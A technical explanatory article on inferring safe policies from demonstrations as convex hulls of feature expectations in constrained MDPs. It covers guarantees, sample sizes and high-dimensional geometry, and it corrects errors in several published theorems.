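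where $\mu$ must also be an occupancy measure that the dynamics allow, which is a further set of linear equations. With 100 demonstrations and ten features, 100 extra unknowns and 11 equations replace the 61 million limits. For larger systems, the algorithm of Miryoosefi and colleagues is another way around the facets. It works with any solver for ordinary reinforcement learning and requires only a way to find the closest point of the target set. For a hull, that is a small optimisation over the weights. The algorithm looks for a policy inside the set and takes account of reward by searching for the highest level that is still attainable.

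With few demonstrations, the hull can be flat. Two demonstrations give a line segment, and with ten features the hull has no volume unless there are at least eleven demonstrations. A flat hull is still safe, but a new policy falls inside it only if it matches some combinations of features exactly, which an ordinary policy search will rarely do.

### Why no larger set is guaranteed

Corollary 1 of Lindner and colleagues is the counterpart of the result for states. If a policy $\pi$ lies outside the hull, its feature expectations violate at least one facet inequality. If the inferred CMDP is the true one, every demonstration is safe but $\pi$ is not, so a learner that certified $\pi$ from these demonstrations would be wrong.

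The corollary adds that the demonstrators can also be optimal. If the reward is the same at every step, every safe policy is optimal, including the demonstrated ones. The conclusion also holds for demonstrators with real goals, such as pilots, even if the learner knows each one's reward and knows that each did as well as the limits allowed. The hull lies inside the true safe set, so a demonstrated policy that is best in the true safe set is also best in the hull. The evidence is therefore still consistent with the hull being the whole safe set.

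A learner that knows the rewards can therefore identify some behaviour as unsafe, but it cannot certify any more behaviour as safe. For that, it has to know something about the constraints, such as how many there are or the direction of the costs.

### When a feature can only do harm

A fourth pilot plans a route entirely over fields, with feature expectations of (0, 0). Nobody would call this less safe than the other routes, but (0, 0) lies outside the triangle, so the learner doesn't certify the route. The demonstrations don't rule out a requirement that the drone spend a minute over the motorway, perhaps to inspect it.

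Suppose, though, that the learner knows that more time over houses or over the motorway never makes a flight safer. In a linear cost, this means that every weight in $\phi_j$ is zero or positive. The learner can then certify every policy whose feature expectations lie at or below some point of the hull:

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathbf{f}(\pi_i) \ \text{ in every feature} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f}(\pi_i) \le \xi_j.$$

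To check a policy, the learner solves the same kind of linear program as for the hull, but with inequalities instead of equations for the features. For the drone, (0, 0) now passes because it lies below (1, 1).

If only some of the features are harmful, the learner extends the hull downwards in those features and keeps the equations for the rest. For features where more is safer, such as the distance to other aircraft, it extends the hull upwards. The true safe set in the drone example is the triangle of non-negative points with a total of at most 5:

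| What the learner knows | Share of the true safe set that it certifies | (0, 0) certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the direction of the costs | 36% | no |
| Time over houses can only do harm | 60% | no |
| Time over either can only do harm | 92% | yes |

The remaining 8% lies in two corners, where the drone spends more than 4 minutes over houses or more than 4 over the motorway. No pilot has done that, and a separate cap of 4 minutes on each would also fit the data. In general, the extended set is the largest one that the learner can guarantee with this knowledge. If a point lies outside the extended set, some linear limit allows the whole set but excludes the point. That limit can't have a negative weight on any harmful feature, because the set extends downwards forever and a negative weight would make the weighted sum there arbitrarily large. So the learner can't rule out this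 limit, and can't guarantee that the point is safe.

Economists and operations researchers use the same approach in data envelopment analysis, which compares the efficiency of similar units, such as hospitals or bank branches. The analyst doesn't know how much output a given amount of input can produce, and infers the feasible combinations from observed units (*Operational Research*, 2023). The assumptions include convexity and "free disposability", which means that a unit that can produce some output from some input can also produce less from the same input, or the same output from more input (*Robust DEA efficiency scores*, 2016). For example, a clinic that treats 100 patients with ten nurses could treat 90 with ten, or 100 with twelve. *A reference-searching-based algorithm for large-scale data envelopment analysis computation* (2017) describes the resulting feasible set as a hull that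 extends towards higher inputs and lower outputs.

A harmful feature corresponds to an output here, since smaller values are always acceptable, and a protective feature corresponds to an input. Some versions of data envelopment analysis also assume constant returns to scale, so the weights don't have to sum to one. The safety learner can't make that assumption, because it could then double the demonstration at (4, 1) and certify (8, 2), which has twice the permitted total.

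*Operational Research* reports that efficient units may form only a "best-practice frontier", which is the best performance observed and not the limit of what is possible. Likewise, the facets of a safety hull mark how far demonstrators have gone within the safety limits, not the limits themselves.

The extension is safe only if the learner is right about which direction is safe for each extended feature. Suppose the second feature were minutes within radio range and the real rules required at least one such minute per flight. The three demonstrations and their hull would still be safe, but the extended set would contain (0, 0), a flight that never comes within radio range. A learner that is unsure which direction is safe for a feature should leave that feature out of the extension.

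### Safe on average, not on every run

Theorem 1 limits only the expected cost, so individual runs can exceed the limit, as in any CMDP. In the driving experiments of Lindner and colleagues, one of the limits permits collisions in less than 5% of the steps, so some policies in the hull may crash even though they all meet it.

A limit on expected cost still restricts individual runs somewhat. If the cost can't be negative, Markov's inequality shows that at most half of the runs have a cost of at least twice the limit, and at most a tenth have a cost of at least ten times the limit. If the cost is 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a collision, so any policy in the hull keeps that probability within the limit.

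Zhang and colleagues define safety more strictly, requiring the constraint to hold at every step with probability one. If the demonstrators meet a rule of this kind, a mixture policy does too, because each run follows one of them. Other policies in the hull may not. Suppose that no single flight may spend more than 5 minutes over houses, and that one pilot always spends 1 minute there and the other always spends 4. Choosing between the two pilots by coin flip gives an average of 2.5 minutes, the midpoint of the hull, and never breaks the rule. A policy that spends 10 minutes there on a quarter of its flights and none on the rest has the same average, but it breaks the rule on that quarter of its flights.

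The hull does guarantee safety on individual runs when a cost is never negative and its limit is zero, because an expected cost of zero then means that the cost of a run is zero with probability one. So if collisions are among the features and no demonstrator ever collides, every policy in the hull has zero expected collisions and doesn't collide either.

This works because the learner was told what counts as a collision. Without that information, it can use the occupancy measure as its features. Every weighted average of the demonstrations then has zero occupancy wherever all the demonstrations do, so the hull contains only policies that stay within the state-action pairs some demonstrator has used. Similarly, a learner with no assumption about the shape of the safe set could certify only the grid cells that demonstrators had visited.

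### When the dynamics change

The inequality $\phi_j^{\top}\mathbf{f} \le \xi_j$ contains the costs and the limit but not the transition probabilities. A vector of feature expectations that was safe in the old environment is therefore safe in any new one with the same costs and limits. The hull remains valid there, and so do the costs and limits in the inferred CMDP. But a policy's feature expectations depend on the dynamics, so those of a demonstrated policy can fall outside the hull in the new environment even if the policy is unchanged.

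Suppose a robot makes ten-step trips along a path beside a lawn. On dry ground, each fast step lands on the grass with probability 0.2, and slow steps never do. The hidden limit is 2 expected steps on the grass per trip. One demonstrator always moves fast and averages 2 steps on the grass, and another always moves slowly and averages none. If steps on the grass are the only feature, the hull is the interval from 0 to 2. In wet weather, the probability rises to 0.5, so the fast demonstrator's policy averages 5 steps on the grass and breaks the limit. The interval from 0 to 2 is still safe, and a learner that recalculates with the new probability can take up to four fast steps per trip.

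Lindner and colleagues identify the same weakness in learners that imitate the demonstrators' policies, which can become unsafe under new dynamics. Learners that infer rewards have a related difficulty. Suppose a person always turns left at a fork, and the left path leads to the kitchen. The person may like turning left or may like the kitchen. The recordings fit both explanations, but the two predict different behavior if the kitchen moves. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves more generally that if any reward function is possible, the inferred reward may not carry over to new transition probabilities and constraint levels, even when the probabilities change only slightly. A suitable restriction on the possible rewards removes the problem. The hull avoids it in another way, because the learner certifies only what is safe under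 every explanation instead of choosing one.

Qadri and colleagues study constraints that mark the states from which a violation is inevitable. Which states those are depends on the dynamics, such as the system's brakes. Feature expectations cover everything that happens later in the run, so the expected cost of a policy that enters such a state already includes the eventual violation. But the learner must calculate that cost with the new system's brakes, not the demonstrator's.

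A valid hull may not be useful in the new environment. If the learner in the lawn example also counts fast steps, and lists them first, the demonstrations become (10, 2) and (0, 0), and the hull is the segment between them. On that segment there is one expected step on the grass for every five fast steps, but in wet weather there is one for every two. A wet-weather policy can therefore match the segment only at (0, 0), so the learner certifies only moving slowly all the way. The limit does not depend on the number of fast steps, but counting them makes the hull depend on the old weather. If neither feature can ever make a trip safer, the downward extension certifies more policies. For example, four fast steps in wet weather give (4, 2), which lies below (10, 2).

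The occupancy measure is the extreme case. It records how often each action was taken in each state under the old dynamics, and there may be no policy that reproduces those frequencies under new dynamics. A shorter list of features transfers better but is more likely to leave out something the costs depend on. Demonstrations from several environments also help, since the learner can combine them in one hull.

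The proof assumes that the costs and limits are the same in the new environment. Drivers on a dry road may keep to 100 kilometres per hour because a faster car could not stop in time. If speed is the feature, their hull also permits 100 on ice, where the stopping distance is several times longer. The drivers still want to avoid collisions, but the cost of a given speed has changed, so the proof no longer applies. If collisions were the feature, the same demonstrations would give a limit that remains valid on ice.

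## How the hull grows with more demonstrations

A new demonstration can enlarge the hull but never shrink it, because every average of the old demonstrations is still available with zero weight on the new one. The best reward in the hull therefore never falls, and the regret never rises. A demonstration already inside the hull leaves the hull unchanged. It is an average of the other demonstrations, so any average that includes it is also an average of the others.

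With $d$ features, the hull stays flat until there are at least $d+1$ demonstrations. After that, its growth depends on where the demonstrations fall. The drone example limits expected time over houses and motorway to 5 minutes combined, so the true safe set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5). The hull of the three pilots' demonstrations covers 36% of this triangle. Three demonstrations at the corners would cover all of it, while three at random places in it would cover a twelfth on average.

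### Demonstrators who optimise

Demonstrators who pursue a goal as far as the limits allow tend to end up at the corners of the safe set. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's total reward is a linear function of its feature expectations, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. A pilot who gains more from a minute over houses than a minute over the motorway flies at (5, 0). A pilot who gains more over the motorway flies at (0, 5), and one who dislikes both stays over the fields at (0, 0).

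Theorem 3 of Lindner and colleagues uses this to show that the regret vanishes. It assumes linear rewards and exactly optimal demonstrators, and it also assumes that the demonstrators' rewards and the learner's new reward are independent draws from the same distribution. Let $p_v$ be the probability that a reward drawn from this distribution has its optimum at vertex $v$. If one of the $k$ demonstrators was at the vertex that is best for the new reward, the hull contains that vertex and the regret is zero. The new reward favours $v$ with probability $p_v$, and all $k$ demonstrators miss $v$ with probability $(1-p_v)^k$, so

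$$P(\text{regret} > 0) \le \sum_v p_v (1-p_v)^k.$$

Likely vertices appear early, and the learner seldom needs the unlikely ones. Each term with $p_v > 0$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the sum does too.

To get a number of demonstrations, Lindner and colleagues allow a failure probability $\delta$ and divide it equally among the $N$ vertices. Each term must then be at most $\delta/N$. If $p_v \le \delta/N$, this holds for any $k$. Otherwise the term is at most $(1-\delta/N)^k$, which is small enough once

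$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}.$$

This bound is valid but very loose. With four equally likely vertices, the failure probability is exactly $(3/4)^k$, which drops below 5% at 11 demonstrations, but the bound requires 349. It is so high because the proof allows for vertex probabilities as low as $\delta/N$, which is 1.25% here, while the actual probability of each vertex is 25%. The proof also drops the factor $p_v$, which would reduce the contribution of such rare vertices.

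Keeping that factor gives a better bound. The expression $p(1-p)^k$ is largest at $p = 1/(k+1)$, where it is at most $1/(ek)$, with $e \approx 2.718$. The failure probability is therefore at most $N/(ek)$ for any distribution, and $N/(e\delta)$ demonstrations are enough. For a failure probability of 5%:

| Vertices | Needed if all vertices are equally likely | Enough for any distribution, by $N/(e\delta)$ | Required by Theorem 3 |
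|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 30 | 349 |
| 35 | 104 | 258 | 4,583 |
| 4,004 | about 12,000 | about 29,500 | about 904,000 |

The same argument bounds the expected regret. Every reward is between 0 and 1 per step, so no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and the expected regret is at most $N/(ek(1-\gamma))$.

These numbers are for a single new task. Finding all four vertices with 95% probability takes 16 demonstrations instead of 11. The new task must also resemble the old ones. If all the demonstrators turn left or right and the new task is to go straight, the best vertex for the new task may have zero probability of being demonstrated. In that case, more demonstrations of the same kind never remove the regret, though the learner's policy is still safe.

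The linearity of the reward in the features also matters. A pilot who wants to fly past a lake that no feature records may find that the best route has expected minutes of (2, 2), in the middle of the triangle. Such pilots never reach the corners, even when they fly optimally.

### How many vertices there are

The vertex counts in the table come from the upper bound theorem for polytopes. A polytope with ten facets in four dimensions can have up to 35 vertices, and one with 20 facets in ten dimensions can have up to 4,004. A ten-dimensional box, which also has 20 facets, has 1,024 vertices. The maximum grows very quickly with the dimension $d$ because at least $d$ facets meet at every vertex, and the number of ways to choose $d$ facets grows very quickly too.

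Lindner and colleagues say the true safe set has on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ vertices, where $n$ is the number of cost limits. This leaves out the vertices that the dynamics create. The drone has one cost limit, but its safe set has three edges, because flying time over houses or over the motorway can't be negative. In general, the dynamics determine which feature expectations a policy can produce. With finitely many states and actions, these form a polytope, and the true safe set is the part of it within the cost limits. So $n$ has to count the polytope's facets as well as the cost limits.

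With no cost limits, the formula gives zero vertices, but the actual number can be huge. Suppose the features are the occupancy measure and a robot can start in any cell of a 100-cell grid, with four possible moves in each cell. Then every policy that always makes the same move in a given cell is a separate vertex, so there are $4^{100} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{60}$ vertices.

The proof of Theorem 3 still holds after this correction because it uses the actual number of vertices. Only the estimate of that number has to change. Vertices that no reward in the distribution favours also drop out of the sum. A driving task with a few destinations and driving styles may have only a modest number of relevant vertices. In the driving simulation of Lindner and colleagues, about 200 demonstrations were enough for good performance.

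### Demonstrations spread through the interior

Many safe demonstrators don't optimise anything the features record, and their policies are scattered across the safe set. An identity that Bradley Efron published in 1965 covers this case, and *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) explains it by considering one extra point.

Draw $n+1$ points independently from the same distribution and set the last one aside. It lies outside the hull of the other $n$ exactly when it is a vertex of the hull of all $n+1$ (assuming that no two points coincide). The points are interchangeable, so the last one is as likely to be a vertex as any other, and this probability is the expected number of vertices divided by $n+1$. If the points are spread uniformly over the safe set, the probability of landing outside the hull is also the expected uncovered share:

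$$\mathbb{E}[\text{uncovered share after } n \text{ points}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{vertices of the hull of } n+1 \text{ points}]}{n+1}.$$

For three random pilots in the triangle, the identity uses the expected number of vertices among four random points. By a classical result, all four are vertices with probability ⅔, and otherwise one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. The expected number is therefore $4 \cdot \tfrac23 + 3 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac{11}{3}$. Dividing by 4 gives an expected uncovered share of 11⁄12, so the three pilots cover 1⁄12 of the triangle on average.

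A unit square is a simple model of two features with separate caps. For 101 random points in the square, the expected number of vertices is about 12.0, so 100 demonstrations leave 12.0/101, or 11.9%, uncovered. This comes from an exact formula for the square,

$$\frac{8}{3(n+1)}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n+1}\frac{1-2^{-k}}{k} - \frac{1}{(n+1)\,2^{n+1}}\right).$$

For large $n$, the formula is close to $\tfrac83 \ln n / n$, which gives 12.3% for 100 points.

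For a learner, reward usually matters more than area. Suppose the reward is the sum of the two features, so the best safe policy is at the corner (1, 1) and earns 2. The third column of the table shows how far short of 2 the best policy in the hull falls on average.

| Random demonstrations in the square | Uncovered share | Average regret, as a share of the best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 33% |
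| 10 | 56% | 19% |
| 100 | 11.9% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.24% | 0.6% |

As the number of demonstrations grows from 100 to 10,000, the uncovered share falls by a factor of about 50, but the regret falls by a factor of only 10. The regret falls more slowly because the best policy is at a corner, and a hull of random points covers the corners last. In $d$ dimensions, the regret for such a reward falls like $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes about $2^d$ times as many demonstrations.

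Optimising demonstrators do much better than demonstrators spread evenly through the safe set. Suppose the true safe set is a disc, which is possible if a limit is convex but not linear, and each reward points in a random direction. One hundred optimisers all land on the rim, and their hull leaves about 0.4% of the disc's area uncovered. The average regret is about 0.1% of the best reward. With 100 evenly spread demonstrators, about 16% of the area is uncovered and the average regret is about 6%. Theorem 3 doesn't apply to the disc, which has infinitely many extreme points, but the optimisers' regret still shrinks quickly because some demonstrator is usually very close to the best point.

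Efron's identity also holds for other distributions, as *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities* (2017) notes. The uncovered share is then the probability that the next demonstration falls outside the hull. The learner can estimate it by counting vertices, without assuming anything about the demonstrators' goals. If 30 of 200 independent demonstrations are vertices, the probability that a 200th demonstration lands outside the hull of 199 others is about 15%. This probability is a poor measure of regret, however. When all demonstrations lie on the rim of the disc, each one is a vertex and the next always falls outside the hull, even though the hull already contains a nearly optimal policy.

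### Why flat-sided sets fill up faster

A safe point stays uncovered if a straight cut separates it from all the demonstrations. If a cut removes a slice with $1/n$ of the safe set's volume, the probability that none of $n$ random demonstrations falls in the slice is $(1-1/n)^n$, about 37%. Points near the boundary lie in many slices this small, and points deep inside lie in none. *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (Brunel, 2017) reports a theorem of Bárány and Larman that the expected uncovered volume equals, up to constant factors, the volume of the region made up of all such slices.

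If the safe set is a polytope, the uncovered points cluster around its corners and edges, and for large $n$ the uncovered share is proportional to $(\ln n)^{d-1}/n$. If its boundary is smoothly curved, they form a layer all along it, and the share is proportional to $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. A thousand random points leave uncovered about 3.4% of a disc and 1.8% of a square. Halving the uncovered share of a smooth set takes about 2.8 times as many demonstrations in two dimensions and 45 times as many in ten.

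The rate for polytopes looks much better, but it describes only very large collections. In ten dimensions, $(\ln n)^9/n$ keeps rising until $n$ reaches about 8,100, so it can't describe how the hull fills up during the first few thousand demonstrations.

According to Brunel, no method of estimating an unknown convex set from uniform random points can improve on the rate $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ in the worst case. Some methods can do better in special cases. Statisticians have considered enlarging the hull slightly, since it always underestimates the set. If they know the set is a polytope with at most $r$ vertices, they can use the smallest such polytope that contains the data, and the error is then at most of order $r \ln n / n$. Neither method suits a safety learner, because the estimate can extend past the true boundary.

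### Many dimensions

Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid (1992), in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, calculated how many random points are needed for their convex hull to fill most of a cube in $d$ dimensions. If the points come from inside the cube, the number is about $2.136^d$. With noticeably fewer, the share of the cube that the hull covers goes to zero as $d$ grows, and with noticeably more, it goes to one. If the points are random corners of the cube, about $1.213^d$ are enough. In 50 dimensions, that is about $3 \times 10^{16}$ points from the interior, or roughly 16,000 of the cube's $10^{15}$ or so corners.

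Optimising demonstrators produce random corners if every feature has its own upper and lower limit and each demonstrator is equally likely to want more or less of it. Even so, the learner can still have regret when the hull fills the volume. Suppose a new task gives one point for each of the 50 features at its preferred end. The best of 16,000 random corners typically has 38 or 39 features right, so the learner loses more than a fifth of the available reward. It can reach the best corner only if a demonstrator had exactly the same 50 preferences.

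Machine-learning researchers have studied the same geometry to find out whether a trained model only interpolates between its training examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) measured how many test images fall in the convex hull of the training images. In one experiment, they described about a million training images by randomly selected features from a trained neural network. The hull contained 90% of the test images with 10 features, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30.

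Their simulations also show that what matters is the dimension of the smallest flat space containing all the data, even if fewer numbers could describe each data point. A learner can therefore add a feature that is a weighted sum of existing ones without needing more demonstrations, but adding a feature with a curved relationship to them requires many more. Suppose that drivers keep constant speeds and the learner records both the speed and its square. A driver at 50 has the point (50, 2500), while the average of drivers at 40 and 60 is (50, 2600). No driver's point lies in the hull of the points for drivers at other speeds, although a single number describes each driver.

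Balestriero and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem they attribute to Bárány and Füredi. As they state it, the probability that a new random point in a $d$-dimensional ball falls in the hull of $N$ others goes to one if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to zero if it is below. The claim that it goes to one can't be right. Let $x$ be in the hull of points $v_1, \dots, v_N$ in a ball of radius 1 around the origin, with $x = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$. Then $\|x\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\, x^{\top}v_i$, so at least one $v_i$ has $x^{\top}v_i \ge \|x\|^2$, and $x$ lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to $v_i$. Each of these $N$ balls has a radius of at most ½, and so at most $2^{-d}$ of the original ball's volume. Together they contain the whole hull, so the hull covers at most $N/2^d$ of the original ball. With $N = 2^{d/2}$, which is above the stated threshold, that fraction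 is at most $2^{-d/2}$, which goes to zero.

Bárány and Füredi's result concerns a different event, that all $N$ points are vertices of their hull. Each point has a chance of at most $N/2^d$ of lying in the hull of the others, so the expected number of such points is at most $N^2/2^d$. This bound reaches one around $N = 2^{d/2}$, which explains the threshold. The first interior points can appear while the hull still fills only a tiny part of the ball. The mistake made the required number of examples too low, so the main conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues, that this number grows exponentially with dimension, still holds.

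Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that, in the last hidden layer of typical neural networks, most test examples do lie in the hull of the training examples. So the choice of features can matter as much as their number. He also found that closeness to the training examples predicts a model's accuracy better than being in the hull does. A safety learner can't use closeness instead, because even a point just outside the hull may be unsafe.

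Unlike a classifier, which has to handle whatever image arrives, the learner can search for a policy inside the hull. In many dimensions, the main drawback of a small hull is therefore lost reward, although a very small hull can also make the search difficult.

### Demonstrators who are only roughly optimal

Real demonstrators are rarely perfect, and Theorem 4 of Lindner and colleagues replaces exact optimality with Boltzmann rationality. Each demonstrator picks a safe policy at random, with a probability density proportional to $\exp(\beta G(\pi))$, where $G(\pi)$ is the expected total reward. With $\beta = 0$ all safe policies are equally likely, and with a large $\beta$ nearly all demonstrators are close to the best. The theorem states that the regret is exactly zero with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

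$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = \exp\!\Big(\!-\frac{\beta d}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

demonstrations.

The proof has a gap because it treats a density as a probability. It shows that the density is at least $\Delta$ at every safe policy, then uses $\Delta$ as the probability that a demonstrator picks a given vertex. If a demonstrator can choose from a continuous range of policies, the probability of picking any particular one is zero.

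The theorem itself fails in a small example with one state, where only the first step counts. A risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a cautious action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost must be at most ½. A policy is safe if it takes the risky action with probability at most ½, and the best safe policy takes it with probability exactly ½. With one feature, two vertices, $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, Theorem 4 requires nine demonstrations. But no demonstrator ever picks exactly ½, so the regret is positive with probability one, however many demonstrations there are. After nine demonstrations, the regret averages about 0.04, which is 8% of the best safe policy's reward.

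Restricting the demonstrators to finitely many policies only partly closes the gap. The probabilities of $M$ policies sum to one, so they can't all be at least $\Delta$ when $M$ is greater than $1/\Delta$. With ten policies and $\beta$ close to zero, each has a probability of about 10%, while $\Delta$ is close to one. A correct lower bound is $\exp(-\beta/(1-\gamma))/M$. With this in place of $\Delta$, the theorem holds if the rewards are linear and the $M$ policies include one at every relevant vertex.

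For a continuous range of policies, the learner has to accept a small regret $\varepsilon$ instead of none. It then needs a demonstration close to the best vertex, which occurs with positive probability. In the example, a regret of at most 0.05 requires a demonstrator who takes the risky action with a probability between 0.45 and 0.5. Each demonstrator falls in that range with a probability of at least 10%, whatever the value of $\beta$, so 29 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence. In $m$ dimensions, the region close to a vertex has a volume proportional to $\varepsilon^m$, so the required number of demonstrations grows like $\varepsilon^{-m}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Theorem 4's other claim, that the expected regret goes to zero, therefore still holds for linear rewards, but in high dimensions this can take far more demonstrations than the formula for $k$ suggests.

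### Choosing which demonstrations to use

A large collection usually contains many demonstrations that barely change the hull, but each one can add facets, which become constraints for the policy search. Lindner and colleagues therefore build the hull one demonstration at a time. They start with a random demonstration and repeatedly add the one furthest from the current hull, solving a small quadratic program to find each remaining demonstration's distance. They stop when the furthest is closer than a chosen distance $\varepsilon$, or when they reach a maximum number of points.

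The smaller hull is safe because it lies inside the hull of all the demonstrations. If every discarded demonstration is within $\varepsilon$ of the smaller hull, so is every average of demonstrations, because the distance to a convex set is a convex function. For a linear reward with weights $\theta$, the learner then loses at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. The earlier three drone pilots have expected minutes of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1). Suppose a fourth has (0.9, 2), which is 0.1 outside the triangle formed by the other three. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the learner discards this point and gives up at most a tenth of a minute over houses.

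The bound does not apply if the learner may have stopped for a reason other than the distance, such as reaching the maximum number of points. The hull is still safe in that case.

The furthest-point rule selects from existing demonstrations, but some learners can also request new ones. Lindner and colleagues point out that optimal demonstrations, apart from degenerate cases, also rule out some policies as unsafe. If adding a policy to the hull would place a demonstrated vertex strictly inside it, the policy must be unsafe, because otherwise that demonstrator could have done better. Policies that are neither in the hull nor ruled out are uncertain. Lindner and colleagues suggest these as a starting point for active learning but don't develop a method.

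The learner can grow its hull by picking a facet and asking for a demonstration with a reward that points straight out through it. For the triangle with corners (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5), it could ask a pilot to maximise the total time over houses and motorway. If the best safe total is 5, the sloping edge is part of the true boundary. If the pilot instead demonstrates (3, 3), the learner gains a new vertex. Every request either confirms a facet or finds a vertex, so once the hull has volume, the number of requests is at most the number of facets plus the number of vertices of the true safe set. If that set has ten facets and 35 vertices, the learner recovers all of it in at most 45 such requests. With randomly chosen tasks, 104 demonstrations gave only a 95% chance of zero regret on one new task. The saving depends on demonstrators who can optimise exactly what the learner asks for and who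 choose a vertex when several policies are equally good.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies a similar idea to robots moving around unknown obstacles. It models the constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm draws several plausible constraints from the model and, for each one, finds the boundary point where the model's uncertainty is highest. It uses these points to choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. In tests with a simulated unicycle and quadrotor and a real seven-joint arm, it inferred the constraints more accurately than the same approach with random starts and goals.

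The Gaussian process's estimate of the constraint may be too loose or too strict. But if the safe set is convex, a learner could use the same requests to extend its hull, since a trajectory that runs along a limit reaches further out than one that stays well clear of it. A badly chosen start or goal would then waste a demonstration but would not make the hull unsafe.

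## Estimation error and demonstrations that were not safe

The safety proofs assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's feature expectations exactly and that every demonstration is safe. In practice the learner estimates these expectations by averaging a finite number of recorded runs, and some demonstrators violate the safety constraints. Recording more runs reduces the estimation error but does not remove an unsafe demonstration from the hull.

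### How many runs are enough

Suppose the learner records $m$ runs of each demonstrated policy and builds the hull from the averages $\hat{\mathbf{f}}(\pi_i)$. If the recorded runs happen to have a higher cost than the policy does on average, the estimated point lies too far out, and the hull may extend past a limit. If they have a lower cost, the point lies further inside that limit, so the error is not dangerous.

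If no estimated cost is more than $\varepsilon$ too high, every policy in the estimated hull is within $\varepsilon$ of every limit, because averaging cannot enlarge the error:

$$J_j(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_j^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{f}}(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\,\big(J_j(\pi_i) + \varepsilon\big) \le \xi_j + \varepsilon.$$

Hoeffding's inequality gives the chance of a larger error. For the average of $m$ independent values between 0 and $R$, the chance of exceeding the expectation by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\exp(-2m\varepsilon^2/R^2)$. If each step costs between 0 and 1, a run's discounted total lies between 0 and $R = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $k$ policies and $n$ constraints there are $nk$ estimates, so the chance that any of them is too high is at most $nk$ times as large. It stays below $\delta$ if

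$$m \ge \frac{\ln(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, 20 policies, 3 constraints, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this gives 355 runs per policy, or 7,100 in all. The learner doesn't know how many constraints there are, but the number has little effect on the runs needed. With 300 constraints, the learner would need 585 runs per policy.

Theorem 5 of Lindner and colleagues gives the same kind of guarantee with only $d\ln(nk/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma))$ runs. With 5 features, that is 178, about half of 355. The smaller number comes from a mistake in the proof. McDiarmid's inequality uses the square of the most that one run can change the estimate, but the proof omits the square. The proof also takes the largest possible total cost to be $d/(1-\gamma)$. Squaring that value would give 8,863 runs, but the lemma behind the theorem already assumes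 that each step has a cost of at most 1, so the largest total is $1/(1-\gamma)$ and 355 runs are enough.

The theorem's guarantee can fail at the sample size it prescribes. Suppose that each of 20 demonstrators flips a fair coin at the start of a run, separately for each of three constraints, to decide whether to incur a cost of 1 at every step or at none. Each total cost is then 10 or 0, and each expected cost is 5, exactly at the limit. After the prescribed 178 runs per demonstrator, the chance that at least one of the 60 estimated costs exceeds 6 is about 23%, while the theorem's bound is 5%. A policy whose true feature expectations equaled that demonstrator's estimates would be in the estimated hull but exceed the limit by more than 1. After 355 runs per demonstrator, the chance is about 0.4%.

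| Features | Discount factor | Runs per policy, by Hoeffding's inequality | Runs per policy, by Theorem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 355 | 178 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 355 | 710 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 35,451 | 1,773 |

The theorem's sample size is too small whenever there are fewer than $1/(1-\gamma)$ features, and the shortfall grows as the discount factor approaches 1. The number in the last row is large partly because the requirement is stricter there, where an excess of 1 is 1% of the largest possible total instead of 10%. Lindner and colleagues use the same lemma to bound the regret with estimated feature expectations, so their sample sizes need the same correction. Their conclusion that the errors vanish as the number of runs grows still holds.

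### The guaranteed hull

A learner that cannot accept even a small excess can use only the points that are in the hull wherever the true feature expectations lie within their margins of error. If $C_i$ is a confidence region that very probably contains $\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$, this set is

$$\bigcap_{x_1 \in C_1, \dots, x_k \in C_k} \mathrm{conv}(x_1, \dots, x_k),$$

the intersection of all the hulls that the data allow. Sember (2011), in *Guarantees concerning geometric objects with imprecise points*, studied such guaranteed objects for points in the plane, alongside "possible" objects, which describe what holds for at least one placement of the points. For convex hulls, *Preprocessing Disks for Convex Hulls, Revisited* (2025) credits Nagai and Tokura with computing both the intersection and the union of all possible hulls. A safety learner needs the intersection.

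The three drone pilots from earlier had expected minutes over houses and motorway of (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1). If these are estimates and each number could be off by half a minute, the points guaranteed to be in the hull form a triangle with corners (1.5, 1.5), (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), which has a ninth of the original area. If each number could be off by a full minute, no point is guaranteed to be in the hull. The true values could be (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), whose hull contains only totals of at most 3 minutes, or (5, 2), (2, 5) and (2, 2), whose hull contains only totals of at least 4, so no policy is in both hulls.

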